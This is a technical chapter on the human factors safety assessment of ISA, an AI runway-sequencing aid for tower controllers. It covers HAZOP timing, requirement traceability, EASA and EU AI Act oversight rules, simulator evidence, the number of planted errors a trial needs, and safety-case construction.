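Stroeve and colleagues consider HAZOP suitable from level 3 of the nine-level readiness scale, where a concept has been shown to work in principle, to level 9, where the system is in operation. They suggest repeating it as the design develops. A team might run a HAZOP at level 4 to find the critical problems, another at level 6 to see whether the changes have solved them, and a third at level 7 or 8 to cover the finished software, procedures and training. The other placements in the table are judgements based on what each method needs.

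| Design stage | Suitable method | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | Whole-system scoping, then STPA | A list of the people, equipment and suppliers involved, and a rough control structure |
| Tasks allocated, no prototype yet | Paired-loop analysis; SHERPA for critical operations | A diagram of the activity; an HTA that includes the AI's tasks |
| Early prototype | First HAZOP | An OSD, operators who have tried the prototype, and a developer who knows how it handles bad data |
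| Realistic simulation | Second HAZOP; updated STPA | Observations of what operators did, and a list of design changes |
| Preparation for live use | Third HAZOP; SHERPA for the new procedures; HRA with ranges instead of single values | Final software, draft procedures, and measured rates of detecting errors |
| Live use and each retraining | Repeat of the analyses that the change affects | Incident reports, and details of what has changed in the model, the traffic or the staff |

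## Turning the analysis into design documents

ISA's HAZOP team recommended considering a short delay before ISA rearranges the strips. A programmer can't implement that without knowing how long the delay should be and what should happen if the controller clears an aircraft during it. Somebody has to turn each finding into an instruction precise enough to follow, and put it in a document that the programmer, trainer or manager uses.

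### Where each finding goes

The examples below come from ISA's published results unless marked as illustrations.

| Document | What it fixes | ISA example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | How people will use the system, where and for what | ISA proposes an order at a single-runway airport, and the controller decides |
| System requirement | What the software must do | Change no more than three strips at a time |
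| Interface specification | What users see and hear, and when | Make changes of order more prominent |
| Operating limits | The conditions in which people may use the system | No ISA proposals in winds outside the training data (illustration) |
| Procedure | The steps people follow | Click on an aircraft's strip before clearing it by radio (illustration) |
| Staffing plan | How many people are on duty, and with which skills | A second controller at peak times (illustration) |
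| Training plan | What people must learn and keep practising | Recognise the conditions in which ISA is less reliable |
| Hazard log entry | A hazard's causes, safeguards, owner and status | Controller misses a wrong sequence; open until a test shows otherwise (illustration) |

One finding often leads to entries in several documents. For example, ISA's landing times may be wrong in winds that its training data didn't cover. Stroeve and colleagues suggest developing the model with data from real operations, which would be a system requirement. They also suggest showing how certain ISA's output is, which belongs in the interface specification, and teaching controllers when to doubt it, which belongs in the training plan.

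Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard first, then add technical safeguards, and rely on procedures and training last, because these only work if someone remembers them under pressure. The team should therefore improve the data before turning to training people, but it will probably need to do both because no data set covers every wind condition.

An operating limit is useful only if someone can tell when conditions exceed it. A wind gauge beside the runway measures the wind there, but an arriving aircraft spends several minutes in the winds higher up. A limit based on the gauge alone could leave ISA running in conditions its developers meant to exclude.

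The team tracks all this in the hazard log. Stroeve and colleagues recommend keeping one throughout development and recording how well each safeguard has worked. If the safeguard is training, the team should keep the entry open until it has evidence that the training works, though a team under pressure may be tempted to close it as soon as the training plan mentions the hazard.

### What the ISA team agreed to change

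Stroeve and colleagues list the design changes that came out of their assessment of ISA's final prototype. ISA's development and management teams accepted all of them, but most are still too general to implement.

The limit of three strips came from the HAZOP, where the team worried that heavy traffic could set off one new sequence after another. The limit keeps each change small, but it doesn't stop ISA from making a small change every ten seconds. A fuller requirement would also set a minimum time between changes, say 30 seconds, with an exception for changes that prevent an unsafe gap. Without the exception, the minimum time could delay the warning about BAW412.

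The certainty indicator has to show whether the proposed order is in doubt, which isn't the same as how precise the landing time is. In the earlier invented example, a departure needed the next arrival to be at least 130 seconds away. Suppose ISA predicts 145 seconds and is usually right to within 20. The real time could then be as low as

145 − 20 = 125 seconds,

so the departure might not fit, and ISA should mark its proposal as doubtful. If the prediction were 200 seconds, the same uncertainty wouldn't matter.

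The model's past errors would come from familiar conditions. If the developers estimated the 20 seconds from those errors, the range would probably be too narrow in an unusual wind, when the controller most needs the warning. The requirement should therefore set a separate standard for unusual conditions.

The indicator's position matters too. ISA can explain its proposals at up to six levels of detail, from a headline for a busy controller to an analysis for a data scientist. The designers suggested showing uncertainty at the second and third levels. A controller who has no reason to doubt ISA may never open those levels, so a simple mark on the strip would be safer.

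Controllers also asked for more visible changes of order, sounds for critical warnings, and a clearer meaning for ISA's blinking and exclamation marks. The strips blink for ten seconds when ISA proposes a new order, but the designers said they also blink constantly when the controller makes a mistake. The interface specification should give each signal only one meaning. It should also define which warnings are critical and who may turn off their sounds.

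Some controllers wanted explanations earlier so that they had more time to react. In ISA's operations sequence diagram, the strips blink while ISA is still constructing the explanation, so the controller sees that something has changed before learning why. Controllers also wanted shorter texts or symbols. Showing "BAW412 fast" together with the change and adding the details afterwards could meet both requests.

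Regular work without ISA would go into the training plan, but it affects the staffing plan as well. Suppose a tower has 20 controllers, and each spends two hours every three months practising without ISA in a simulator. That takes

20 × 2 × 4 = 160 controller-hours a year.

If the staffing plan doesn't provide those hours, the tower will probably cancel the practice in its busiest months.

### Tracing one finding

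*Traceability* means that anyone can follow a finding forward to the requirement, design feature and test that address it, and back from each of those to the finding. The table traces one of the critical scenarios that Stroeve and colleagues describe. ISA predicts that a departure can leave before the next arrival and moves the departure ahead of it, but something near the runway distracts the controller at that moment.

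| Link | Content | Published or illustrative |
|---|---|---|
| Task step | Controller decides whether to follow ISA's new order | Published |
| Deviation | "Not done": controller misses the change, then clears the departure after some delay because it is now first on the strips | Scenario published; guideword added as an illustration |
| Possible cause of a wrong order | Training data don't reflect the actual wind, so the predicted landing time is wrong | Published |
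| Consequence | Arrival has to go around; possible collision if nobody recognises the danger in time | Published |
| Requirement | A change stays marked until the controller selects one of the strips that moved | Illustrative; the published feedback asks only for more prominent changes |
| Design feature | A magenta border that remains after the blinking stops | Illustrative |
| Planned test | Insert wrong sequences in the simulator while the controller is distracted, and count how many the controller catches | Inserting wrong sequences published; distraction illustrative |

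Following the table back from the design feature reveals a mistake. The controller clicks on the departure's strip to clear it for take-off, and that click removes the border. The feature meets the requirement, but the controller can still clear the aircraft without noticing the change, which is the deviation the team wanted to prevent. The team could show a second warning when the controller clicks, or require a separate click to acknowledge each change, although ISA's designers wanted to avoid extra clicks.

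Developers can trace the links from each hazard to find any that have no test. They can also trace back from each requirement to find any that have no known reason, which a later team can remove without fear of undoing a safeguard. After an update, such as retraining the landing-time model, they can use the links to find every requirement that depends on the model and repeat the tests for those requirements.

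Machine learning makes this harder because a trained model has no lines of code that a team can match to a requirement. Stroeve and colleagues cite a review by EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, that lists requirements traceability among the problems with applying existing development standards to AI. For ISA's model, the team would have to trace requirements to the training data and test results instead. If the model were required to predict landing times for military aircraft, the team would check the data for military approaches. If there were none, the team would have found a gap before running any tests.

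### Turning an assumption into a requirement

Stroeve and colleagues recommend turning an assessment's assumptions into requirements once the assessment has found the system acceptable. If the assessment assumed that a communication link fails at a certain rate, that rate becomes the highest the designers may allow. ISA's design still needs changes, so it has no requirements yet for use in a real tower. The requirement worked out below is an illustration.

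Assumptions about people are harder to convert into requirements, because a supplier can promise a more reliable link but nobody can guarantee how often a controller will notice errors. Teams often write "the operator shall monitor the system" instead. This is a poor requirement because it doesn't define what the operator should look for, how quickly they must respond or how often they may miss something, so no test could show that the system fails to meet it. It also gives the designer nothing to build. After an accident, though, people can easily conclude that the operator broke the requirement, because the accident seems to prove that they weren't monitoring well enough.

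Suppose the assumption is that "the controller will notice a wrong sequence". The team first makes this specific. A wrong sequence could mean an order that leaves a smaller gap between two aircraft than the rules require, and noticing it helps only if the controller corrects it before clearing either one.

Next, the team works out how much time the controller has. If ISA changes the order 40 seconds before the controller would normally clear the departure, and judging the new order takes 15 seconds, the controller has to notice the change within

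40 − 15 = 25 seconds.

The strips blink for only 10 of those seconds. For the other 15, the controller has to notice a change that no longer attracts attention, which is a good reason to keep the change marked for longer.

The team then needs a success rate. In the earlier example, a tower that could tolerate 5 missed errors out of 15 needed controllers to catch at least 67%. The requirement might now read:

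"At 40 arrivals and departures an hour, controllers who have completed the standard training shall correct at least 67% of ISA's unsafe sequences before clearing either aircraft."

A simulator team can test this if it also decides how much evidence is enough. If controllers caught 8 of 10 inserted errors, the 80% catch rate would be higher than 67%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%.

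The requirement applies to the display, training, staffing and controllers together. If controllers catch only half the errors, the team should change the design or the working conditions. Telling controllers to concentrate harder would only reword "the operator shall monitor". The team can then write narrower requirements for each part, such as how long the display marks a change.

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan similarly wants human factors requirements to fit the actual equipment and work, be written in terms designers can use, and be verifiable through evidence of how the system performs.

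### How ISA's team adapted the European objectives

A project also has to deal with requirements from outside. ISA's team took several objectives from the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which, as EASA explains, gives guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. Objectives with the prefix HF concern human factors, and those with EXP concern explanations. Stroeve and colleagues publish four of them with the versions written for ISA, shortened here:

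| Objective | EASA's version | ISA's version |
|---|---|---|
| HF-05 | In complex but normal situations, identify a poor strategy and argue for a better one | Recognise when the controller's input may have produced a poor sequence, and suggest a better one |
| HF-28 | Tolerate users' errors | Tolerate manual inputs, adjust to them and keep recommending sequences |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Show explanations of sequences and changes |
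| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available, considering urgency, users' needs and the effect on operations | Give explanations of changes with minimum delay, and more detail as users need it |

ISA's versions are more specific about the tool, but they lose some of the original meaning. ISA's version of EXP-11 requires only that an explanation appears, so a confusing one would satisfy it. If a controller clicked on KLM321 without noticing the new order, ISA could restore the old order and still satisfy its version of HF-28. EASA's version of HF-28 is about errors, so it might also require a warning. HF-05 could cover this if ISA recognised that the restored order was poor.

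ISA's HF-05 also doesn't define a poor sequence. A controller might accept a slower sequence to leave larger gaps, and the developers have to decide whether ISA should object. "Minimum delay" in EXP-15 has the same weakness, since any delay could be the minimum the software allows. A testable version might require a short reason to appear within two seconds for 95% of changes.

### Which official requirements are binding

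The table shows official requirements on human roles as of early October 2026, ranging from laws to research findings. The dates for the EU's AI Act come from Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), and the latest information on aviation comes from AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, published in September.

| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
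| EASA's objectives, including HF-05 | Guidance from March 2024; EASA released a proposed new issue for comment in June 2026 | No |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA still had to respond to them in September | Not yet |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Law; applies to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, from those dates, but only indirectly in aviation |
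| NUREG-0711, Revision 3 | Guide for US nuclear reviewers since 2012 | No |
| US guidance on human factors in medical devices | Final guidance from 2016 | No |
| Seven UK rail principles | Research results | No |

### Article 14 and the aviation rules

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. A manual that tells operators to monitor the system wouldn't be enough if the design made monitoring impractical. Controllers can already override ISA and switch it off, but without a certainty indicator they have little to help them recognise its limits. The article doesn't define how often oversight must succeed to count as effective, so a design team has to set its own figure.

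The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, which could include an AI safety component in an electricity control room, and from August 2028 to AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

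Aviation is different because, as Stroeve and colleagues explain, the AI Act changed the EU's aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account. Article 14 would therefore affect a tool like ISA through EASA's rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its work on these rules, cites the chapter and section of the Act that contain Article 14.

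In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to other areas of aviation. According to AVweb, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which would include a level 2A tool such as ISA. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared when AVweb reported in September.

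The guidance is also changing. The proposed third issue of the concept paper adds level 3, where EASA notes that the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA also lists a level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with users or having any link to decisions. ISA's landing-time model doesn't fit level 0, even though controllers don't use it directly, because its predictions determine the order that the controller sees and are therefore linked to decisions.

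A team that starts now could reasonably use the existing objectives and record how it interpreted each one. If the final rules differ, the team can trace which requirements and tests it has to revise.

### Nuclear plants and medical devices

NUREG-0711 covers the process from early analysis to operation. Reviewers look at the applicant's experience with similar plants, then at how the applicant identified the plant's functions and allocated them. Next they look at the task analysis, staffing and the human actions that matter most for safety. All of this informs the design of the interface, the procedures and the training. Finally, the applicant has to verify and validate the design, check that the finished plant matches it, and monitor people's performance once the plant is running.

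The guide separates verification from validation. In verification, the applicant checks the interface against the task analysis to see whether operators have the information and controls they need. The applicant also checks it against human factors guidelines. In validation, crews use the complete system in realistic scenarios. If ISA went through such a review, verification should reveal that controllers have to judge doubtful landing times without any information about uncertainty, and validation would show whether they can cope without it.

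Applicants may propose other methods, but they still have to meet the NRC's regulations. Part 53, the draft rule for advanced reactors, would require applications to include function analysis and allocation. It was still a proposal when Dickerson and colleagues wrote in December 2025, so applicants should check the current text.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a *use-related risk analysis*. The manufacturer lists the tasks users perform, the errors they could make, the possible harm, and the measures that reduce the risk. A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The manufacturer then tests all critical tasks with representative users.

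Suppose software proposes a drug dose based on a patient's weight, and a nurse has to confirm the weight. If someone has entered pounds as kilograms, the dose will be about 2.2 times too high. With a dangerous drug, confirming the weight is a critical task even if this mistake almost never happens, because the FDA defines critical tasks by the severity of the harm, not its likelihood. A team using the P × C rule from hierarchical task analysis might overlook this task, since a very small probability can make the product small enough to ignore. A team that uses P × C to decide when to stop breaking down tasks should therefore check separately for rare errors with severe consequences.

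The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but US regulations separately require manufacturers of higher-risk devices to validate their designs. A manufacturer that ignores the guidance will need another convincing way to show that people can use its device safely.

### The UK rail principles

The Rail Safety and Standards Board, which carries out research and develops standards for Britain's railways, has produced seven principles for AI. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, describe how the board reviewed 187 papers, mostly on cars, healthcare and aviation, drafted the principles and refined them through interviews with experts. The principles are:

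1. user empowerment
2. ongoing capability development
3. collaborative human-AI teamwork
4. transparency and explainability
5. calibrated trust
6. ethical awareness
7. proactive organisational readiness.

The principles can remind a project team of what it may have overlooked. For instance, a team that has worked only on the software might realise that it has no plan for keeping people's skills up to date. Under the third principle, AI is "an active teammate", which is the team side of the earlier debate. Leach and colleagues call the principles an initial contribution and expect to refine them as companies use them, so their value in rail projects is still uncertain.

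A designer can't test "calibrated trust" without first defining it for a particular control room. Suppose an AI tool suggests how to reroute trains after a breakdown. Controllers with well-calibrated trust would follow most of its good suggestions and reject most of its bad ones. The requirement could be that they follow at least 90% of the good ones and reject at least 70% of the bad ones in the same simulated shift. Both figures are necessary because controllers could meet the first by accepting every suggestion, or the second by rejecting every suggestion.

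## Testing the design and keeping the safety argument current

Testing a requirement such as "reject at least 70% of the bad suggestions" takes people, a simulator and a lot of preparation. A team can check many other requirements in a meeting by going through them one at a time with the people who built the system. A meeting costs much less, so it makes sense to hold it and fix any problems it reveals before booking the simulator.

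### Reviewing ISA against requirements

ISA's team used the Human-AI Teaming Questionnaire (HAIQU), a web app containing 180 human factors requirements, many phrased as questions. The requirements cover eight areas, including roles, communication, training and organisational readiness. Which ones apply depends on the system's maturity and EASA category.

According to Stroeve and colleagues, 95 of them applied to ISA. The designers answered in a one-day meeting with human factors specialists, after the first round of simulator trials. They left out training and organisational readiness because those questions suit a system closer to live use. Some of the published answers, shortened:

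| Question | Designers' answer | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Do licensed users take part in design exercises? | Yes, in focus groups, scenario development and a simulator session | Yes |
| Can the AI detect that the user has misunderstood it, and tell them? | If the controller does something strange and potentially unsafe, ISA blinks and shows an exclamation mark | Yes |
| Can the user see data that the AI ignored, such as outliers? | No, because the team did not pursue the two deepest levels of explanation | No |
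| Can the user ask how uncertain the advice is? | There are no uncertainty estimates at the moment | No |
| Can the user see the trade-offs the AI makes? | This would demand too much of a controller at work | No |

A design may still be safe if an answer is "no". Hiding the trade-offs from a busy controller may well be the right choice. Stroeve and colleagues say that the team should revisit these answers once ISA is more mature.

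Some of the "yes" answers deserve as much attention. The designers counted the second requirement as met because ISA reacts to strange actions, but a controller can misunderstand ISA without doing anything strange. For example, a controller who wrongly believes that ISA has allowed for an unusual wind would follow the proposed order, and ISA would not react.

The designers were also assessing their own work. A team could reduce this problem by requiring evidence for each "yes", such as a recording of ISA warning a confused controller. The team shouldn't add up the answers to get a score, because the missing uncertainty estimates could matter more than a dozen requirements that ISA meets.

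An even quicker review used the Safety Scanning Tool, a set of 108 questions about regulation, safety management, operations and technology. One expert answered them in less than two hours with a moderator's help, and had to justify each answer in writing. The scan showed that nobody had yet evaluated ISA's security. It also led to advice that controllers see examples of ISA's errors during training, so that they know what a wrong sequence looks like.

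### ISA's simulation in spring 2025

A review can establish that a warning exists, but the team has to watch people use it to find out whether it helps them. In spring 2025, eight tower controllers worked with ISA one at a time in a full-scope training simulator of the Alicante tower. They were 23 to 48 years old and had 3 to 17 years of experience (8.7 on average).

Each controller received training in ISA, which ran on a laptop. They then handled a long session of simulated traffic that included a busy period with 40 arrivals and departures an hour. The controllers could choose whether to use ISA. Afterwards, they answered questions about its usefulness, accuracy and overall performance.

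The table shows what they said about the four objectives from the previous section. The last column is an assessment of how far their answers support each one.

| Objective | Controllers' answers | Support for the objective |
|---|---|---|
| HF-05: suggest a better order when the controller's input produces a poor one | Some felt that ISA adapted well when pilots didn't follow instructions; others gave no specific feedback | Weak, because a pilot's disobedience is a different problem from a controller's poor choice |
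| HF-28: adjust to the controller's inputs | All agreed that ISA adapted appropriately to their decisions | Good for deliberate inputs, but unknown for mistaken ones |
| EXP-11: show explanations | Clear, intuitive and helpful | Good for clarity, but a clear explanation can still be wrong |
| EXP-15: give explanations with minimum delay | Mostly well timed, though some wanted more time to react | Partial, with no published delays in seconds |

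The controllers' main criticisms were about the display, the timing of explanations and ISA's caution, and most of these criticisms led to the design changes covered earlier. They also complained that ISA was slow to update and recalculate the sequence. This delay could be a safety problem, because a controller may act on the old sequence while ISA is calculating a new one.

ISA's developers wanted to get more aircraft through safely, but the controllers valued it most as an extra safety net that alerted them to possible conflicts. Stroeve and colleagues rate its effect on efficiency as neutral. If controllers come to use ISA mainly to spot conflicts, the team has another reason to reconsider whether a missed catch-up is less serious than a false alarm, as the hazard review ranked it.

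The trial provides good evidence that experienced controllers can use ISA and mostly like it, but much less evidence that ISA makes the runway safer. Stroeve and colleagues report no comparison with the same traffic without ISA, and they don't say how much each controller used it. They say two simulations showed a benefit for workload but give no figures. The least experienced participant had been a controller for three years, so the results may not apply to trainees who learn the job with ISA.

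Nobody has yet used deliberately wrong sequences to test how well controllers detect ISA's errors, which remains the largest gap in the evidence.

### How many planted errors a trial needs

Even if the same eight controllers returned, each faced one planted error, and all eight caught it, the true miss rate would still be very uncertain.

If controllers miss errors with probability *p*, the chance of eight catches in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

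(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%.

A team with this result could therefore not rule out that controllers miss almost a third of ISA's errors. To bring the upper bound below 5%, it would need 59 catches without a single miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. A miss makes the task harder:

| Planted errors | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 31% |
| 8 | 1 | 47% |
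| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | just under 5% |

Whether a small trial is good enough depends on the requirement. The illustrative requirement in the previous section was that controllers correct at least 67% of unsafe sequences, which allows a miss rate of up to 33%. A trial in which controllers corrected all eight unsafe sequences would just meet it, but one in which they corrected seven of the eight would not.

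The calculation assumes that every planted error is an independent trial with the same chance of a miss, but some controllers miss more errors than others. Suppose one of the eight misses half of ISA's errors and the others miss none. If each controller gets one planted error, there is a 50% chance that nobody misses anything. If each gets seven, the weaker controller would catch them all less than 1% of the time, so the team would almost certainly find the problem.

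To avoid making controllers suspicious, the team might plant no more than two errors an hour. At that rate, 59 errors would take about 30 hours of simulation, or just under four hours for each of the eight controllers. With so few people, the team should be cautious about applying the results to a whole tower.

Measures other than errors can provide more data from the same sessions. ABS's *Beyond Technology Readiness*, a guide from an organisation that certifies ships, includes eye tracking among its methods for assessing how people use a system. If ISA changed the order 30 times in an hour, one hour with each of eight controllers would give

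8 × 30 = 240 observations

of whether the controller looked at the strips while they were blinking. This would be a direct test of the assumption in ISA's operations sequence diagram that the controller becomes aware of a change within ten seconds. A controller who looks at the strips may still misjudge the new order, but one who never looks hasn't checked it.

Some events are too rare to observe reliably in any simulator with real controllers. If a dangerous conflict happened once in 100,000 movements, a simulator running 40 movements an hour would take 2,500 hours to produce one on average. Stroeve and colleagues therefore suggest an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which software represents the aircraft, the pilots and the controller. The team would run it many thousands of times with random variations in reaction times and aircraft positions, then count how often two aircraft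 came into conflict on the runway. The model would still need a realistic value for how often controllers miss ISA's errors, so the trials with people have to come first.

### Human readiness levels

A system that succeeds in simulation may not be ready for the next stage. Engineers rate new technology on a nine-level readiness scale that NASA introduced in the 1970s. In 2021, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale of *human readiness levels* (HRLs), which measure how ready a technology is for the people who will use it.

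| Levels | Stage | What the team should have done by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research and concept | Set out what people will need in order to do the job well |
| 4–6 | Prototypes | Shown a fully mature design in a realistic simulation or the real workplace |
| 7–9 | Full system | Tested it with real users in the real workplace, then monitored how they perform with it in live use |

Stroeve and colleagues place ISA's final prototype at level 5 on this scale too. The simulator was realistic enough for level 6, but that level also requires a "fully matured" design, which ISA did not yet have.

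ABS suggests measurements for each level. Those for level 6 include error rates, timing, reliability estimates and assessments of how well operators understand the situation. Most of the published results from ISA's simulation are opinions, so ISA's team would also have more work to do by this standard. However, ABS notes that there is no standard way to measure human readiness across the whole scale, and that it isn't clear who should be responsible for it.

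The value of a second scale is clearest when the two ratings differ. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024) describes an autonomous ferry with a control room on shore. The ferry had reached technology level 4 or 5 but only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. The project had done a lot of work with users, but nobody had documented it systematically. The team then filled in what was missing, such as how the operators' roles would change and what information they would need.

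The low rating therefore reflected poor records as well as missing work. Poor records matter because a new interface designer who can't find out why operators need a certain alarm could easily remove it.

### What each method cost

Stroeve and colleagues roughly estimate the effort each method took. The person-days in the table are the number of people multiplied by the number of days, which assumes that everyone worked every day.

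| Method | Published effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scan | 2 people, 1 day | 2 |
| Focus groups and display mock-ups | 10 people, 5 days | 50 |
| Task analysis | 4 people, 2 days | 8 |
| HAZOP | 7 people, 1 day | 7 |
| HAIQU review | 6 people, 1 day | 6 |
| Simulation | 8 people, 90 days | 720 |
| Interview on responsibility and liability | 2 people, 1 day | 2 |

On these figures, the simulation accounts for about 90% of the 795 person-days. The true share is probably lower, since eight people are unlikely to have worked on it full-time for 90 days. Stroeve and colleagues explain that running such a simulation may take only a week, while preparation and analysis can each take weeks or months.

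It makes sense to include planted errors from the start. Once a team has built the scenarios and brought in licensed controllers, a few more hours of simulation add relatively little to the cost, while a separate trial later would mean repeating much of the preparation.

Stroeve and colleagues count seven HAZOP participants in their summary of effort, but their detailed description lists only the six mentioned earlier. The difference of one person-day is negligible for a budget, but an assessor reviewing a safety case would want to know whether there was a seventh participant and what that person knew, because the team had no data scientist, which limited what it could examine.

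### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "using ISA at Alicante is at least as safe as working without it". The team splits this into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence. Evidence usually makes a claim more or less likely rather than certain, so the team also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim and what might count against it.

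The branch below covers the controller's role. The claim and its figures come from the earlier illustrations, and the evidence comes from the published work on ISA.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Controllers correct at least 67% of ISA's unsafe sequences before clearing either aircraft |
| Stated use | Alicante, up to 40 movements an hour, controllers with the standard training, the tested version of ISA |
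| Reasoning | At this rate, controllers miss no more than 5 errors in 100 busy hours, which the tower has decided it can tolerate |
| Assumptions | ISA makes no more than 15 errors in 100 busy hours. Controllers do as well in the tower as in the simulator. |
| Evidence for | No aircraft moves without a clearance. Controllers changed ISA's sequences in the simulator, and ISA adapted. HAZOP participants expected to be able to compensate for its failures. |
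| Evidence against | Some participants in the first trials missed the arrows marking a change. ISA gives no uncertainty estimates. Controllers may rely on it too much. |
| Missing | A test with planted errors; ISA's error rate in real traffic |
| Verdict | Not yet supported |

The evidence in favour shows that controllers can overrule ISA, but the claim is that they will do so when it is wrong, which requires them to notice the error. It helps to ask whether each piece of evidence would be different if the claim were false. If controllers missed nine out of ten errors, they would still have full authority, and ISA would still adapt when they clicked on a strip. Only the results of the test with planted errors would be different.

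A safety case should list the evidence against its claim, because the people who write it usually want the system to go ahead. If they only have to collect support, they can fill many pages with accurate statements that don't settle whether the claim is true. The team should answer each piece of contrary evidence with other evidence or a design change, or accept it as a limit on how people may use the system.

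A failed test need not end the project. If controllers caught only 50% of the planted errors, they would miss 7.5 of ISA's 15 errors in 100 busy hours, which is more than the tower can tolerate. The developers could try to cut ISA's errors to 10, of which controllers would miss 5. More of the risk reduction would then come from the model and less from the controllers, so the team would have to show that the model makes that few errors in real traffic.

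The team could test ISA by running it in the real tower without showing its output to the controllers. They could then compare its predicted landing times with the actual ones and count the unsafe orders it would have proposed, without putting any aircraft at risk. This would partly follow Stroeve and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate the landing-time model with data from real operations and unusual conditions such as abnormal winds.

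Stroeve and colleagues don't present a safety case for ISA, but they do rate each area of performance as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, giving more than one rating where they are uncertain. After the last simulation, they dropped "unacceptable" from their ratings for safety, leaving "acceptable" and "tolerable". They call the ratings illustrative, but this one still seems generous. It is hard to rule out unacceptable safety when they list undetected sequencing errors as a possible contributor to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on the runway when it shouldn't be.

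### Evidence about the whole workplace

The branch above covers only the controller and ISA, but a full safety case also has to cover the people and equipment around them. Researchers often leave this part out. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 demonstration projects on AI, robots and autonomous systems, in settings from hospitals to quarries, and finds that only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

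That project, ASSIST, dealt with an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service. Researchers observed and interviewed staff, then organised their findings using a model with six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. This helped them recommend how the service should use the tool.

Another project developed a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would take back control of a car. Its researchers called their framework "human-centred" and involved users in the evaluation. Preston and colleagues disagree with the label because the work focused on the driver and the algorithm and did not examine the wider system.

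The review's figure of one in 22 is better evidence of what researchers tend to neglect than of how dangerous that neglect is. It doesn't mean that the other 21 systems were unsafe. Some of the projects studied law or software techniques and never set out to assess a workplace. The figure also depends on what counts as applying a method. For instance, a project on medication management didn't qualify, even though by its own description it focused on "the clinical system rather than the technology itself".

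Preston and colleagues describe two guides from their own research centre. AMLAS explains how to build a safety case for a machine learning component, and SACE explains how to build one for an autonomous system in its environment. A team could use AMLAS for ISA's landing-time model. SACE would fit the rest of ISA less naturally, because ISA leaves the decisions to the controller.

A new standard for defence systems, IEC 63187, may also help. *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* (Inge, Potiron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard incorporates human factors throughout a system's life, and argues that engineers should treat people as part of a system's design and not just as possible causes of failure. In December 2025 the paper described the standard as a draft due for publication in 2026, so a project should check whether the final version is out before relying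 on it. The standard is intended for complex defence programmes, so an air traffic organisation would have to adapt it.

### Watching the assumptions in live use

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but the work keeps changing after the system enters service. Post and colleagues expect some of the assumptions in a safety case to become invalid during operation. They propose a process that designers or evaluators can repeat throughout a system's life. It uses the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram to examine how design features help people anticipate and control what happens in various scenarios. The designers or evaluators then record the resulting claims about human interaction and the context in which each holds.

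ISA's blinking strips illustrate why the context matters, though this example doesn't reproduce either diagram. The claim might be that a controller can tell which aircraft ISA has just moved. That is reasonable for someone who saw the strips start to blink, but not for a colleague who takes over the position 11 seconds later, when the blinking has stopped. The team should record that the claim doesn't hold during a change of shift, and either change the display or include recent changes in the ISA briefing already proposed for handovers.

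Post and colleagues recommend repeating the process on a schedule to update the evidence, and also watching for signals that the safety case needs revision sooner. For ISA, the signals could come from four kinds of monitoring:

| What to monitor | How | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Count how often controllers choose a different order from ISA's | Fewer overrides could mean that ISA has improved or that controllers have stopped checking |
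| Missed errors | Compare predicted and actual landing times, then find the unsafe orders that controllers followed | A controller who slows an aircraft down also changes its landing time |
| Workload | Controllers' ratings, time spent on the radio, number of changes per hour | People get used to a heavy workload and may stop reporting it |
| Workarounds | Observation and confidential interviews | Controllers may hide them if they expect punishment |

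The number of overrides is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because it can fall while controllers miss more errors. In the earlier invented example, 15 of ISA's 3,000 changes in 100 busy hours were wrong. Suppose that in the first month controllers reject 150 changes, including 9 of the 15 unsafe ones, and that a year later they reject only 60, including 4 of the unsafe ones. They are now missing 11 errors instead of 6, but a manager who sees only the total might conclude that they have learned to work well with ISA. The team can see the problem only by checking which proposals were wrong.

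ISA's model is easier to monitor than the people who use it, because every landing provides a correct answer within minutes. Suppose that its errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 12 seconds. Over 100 landings, the average error should vary by only about

12 / √100 = 1.2 seconds,

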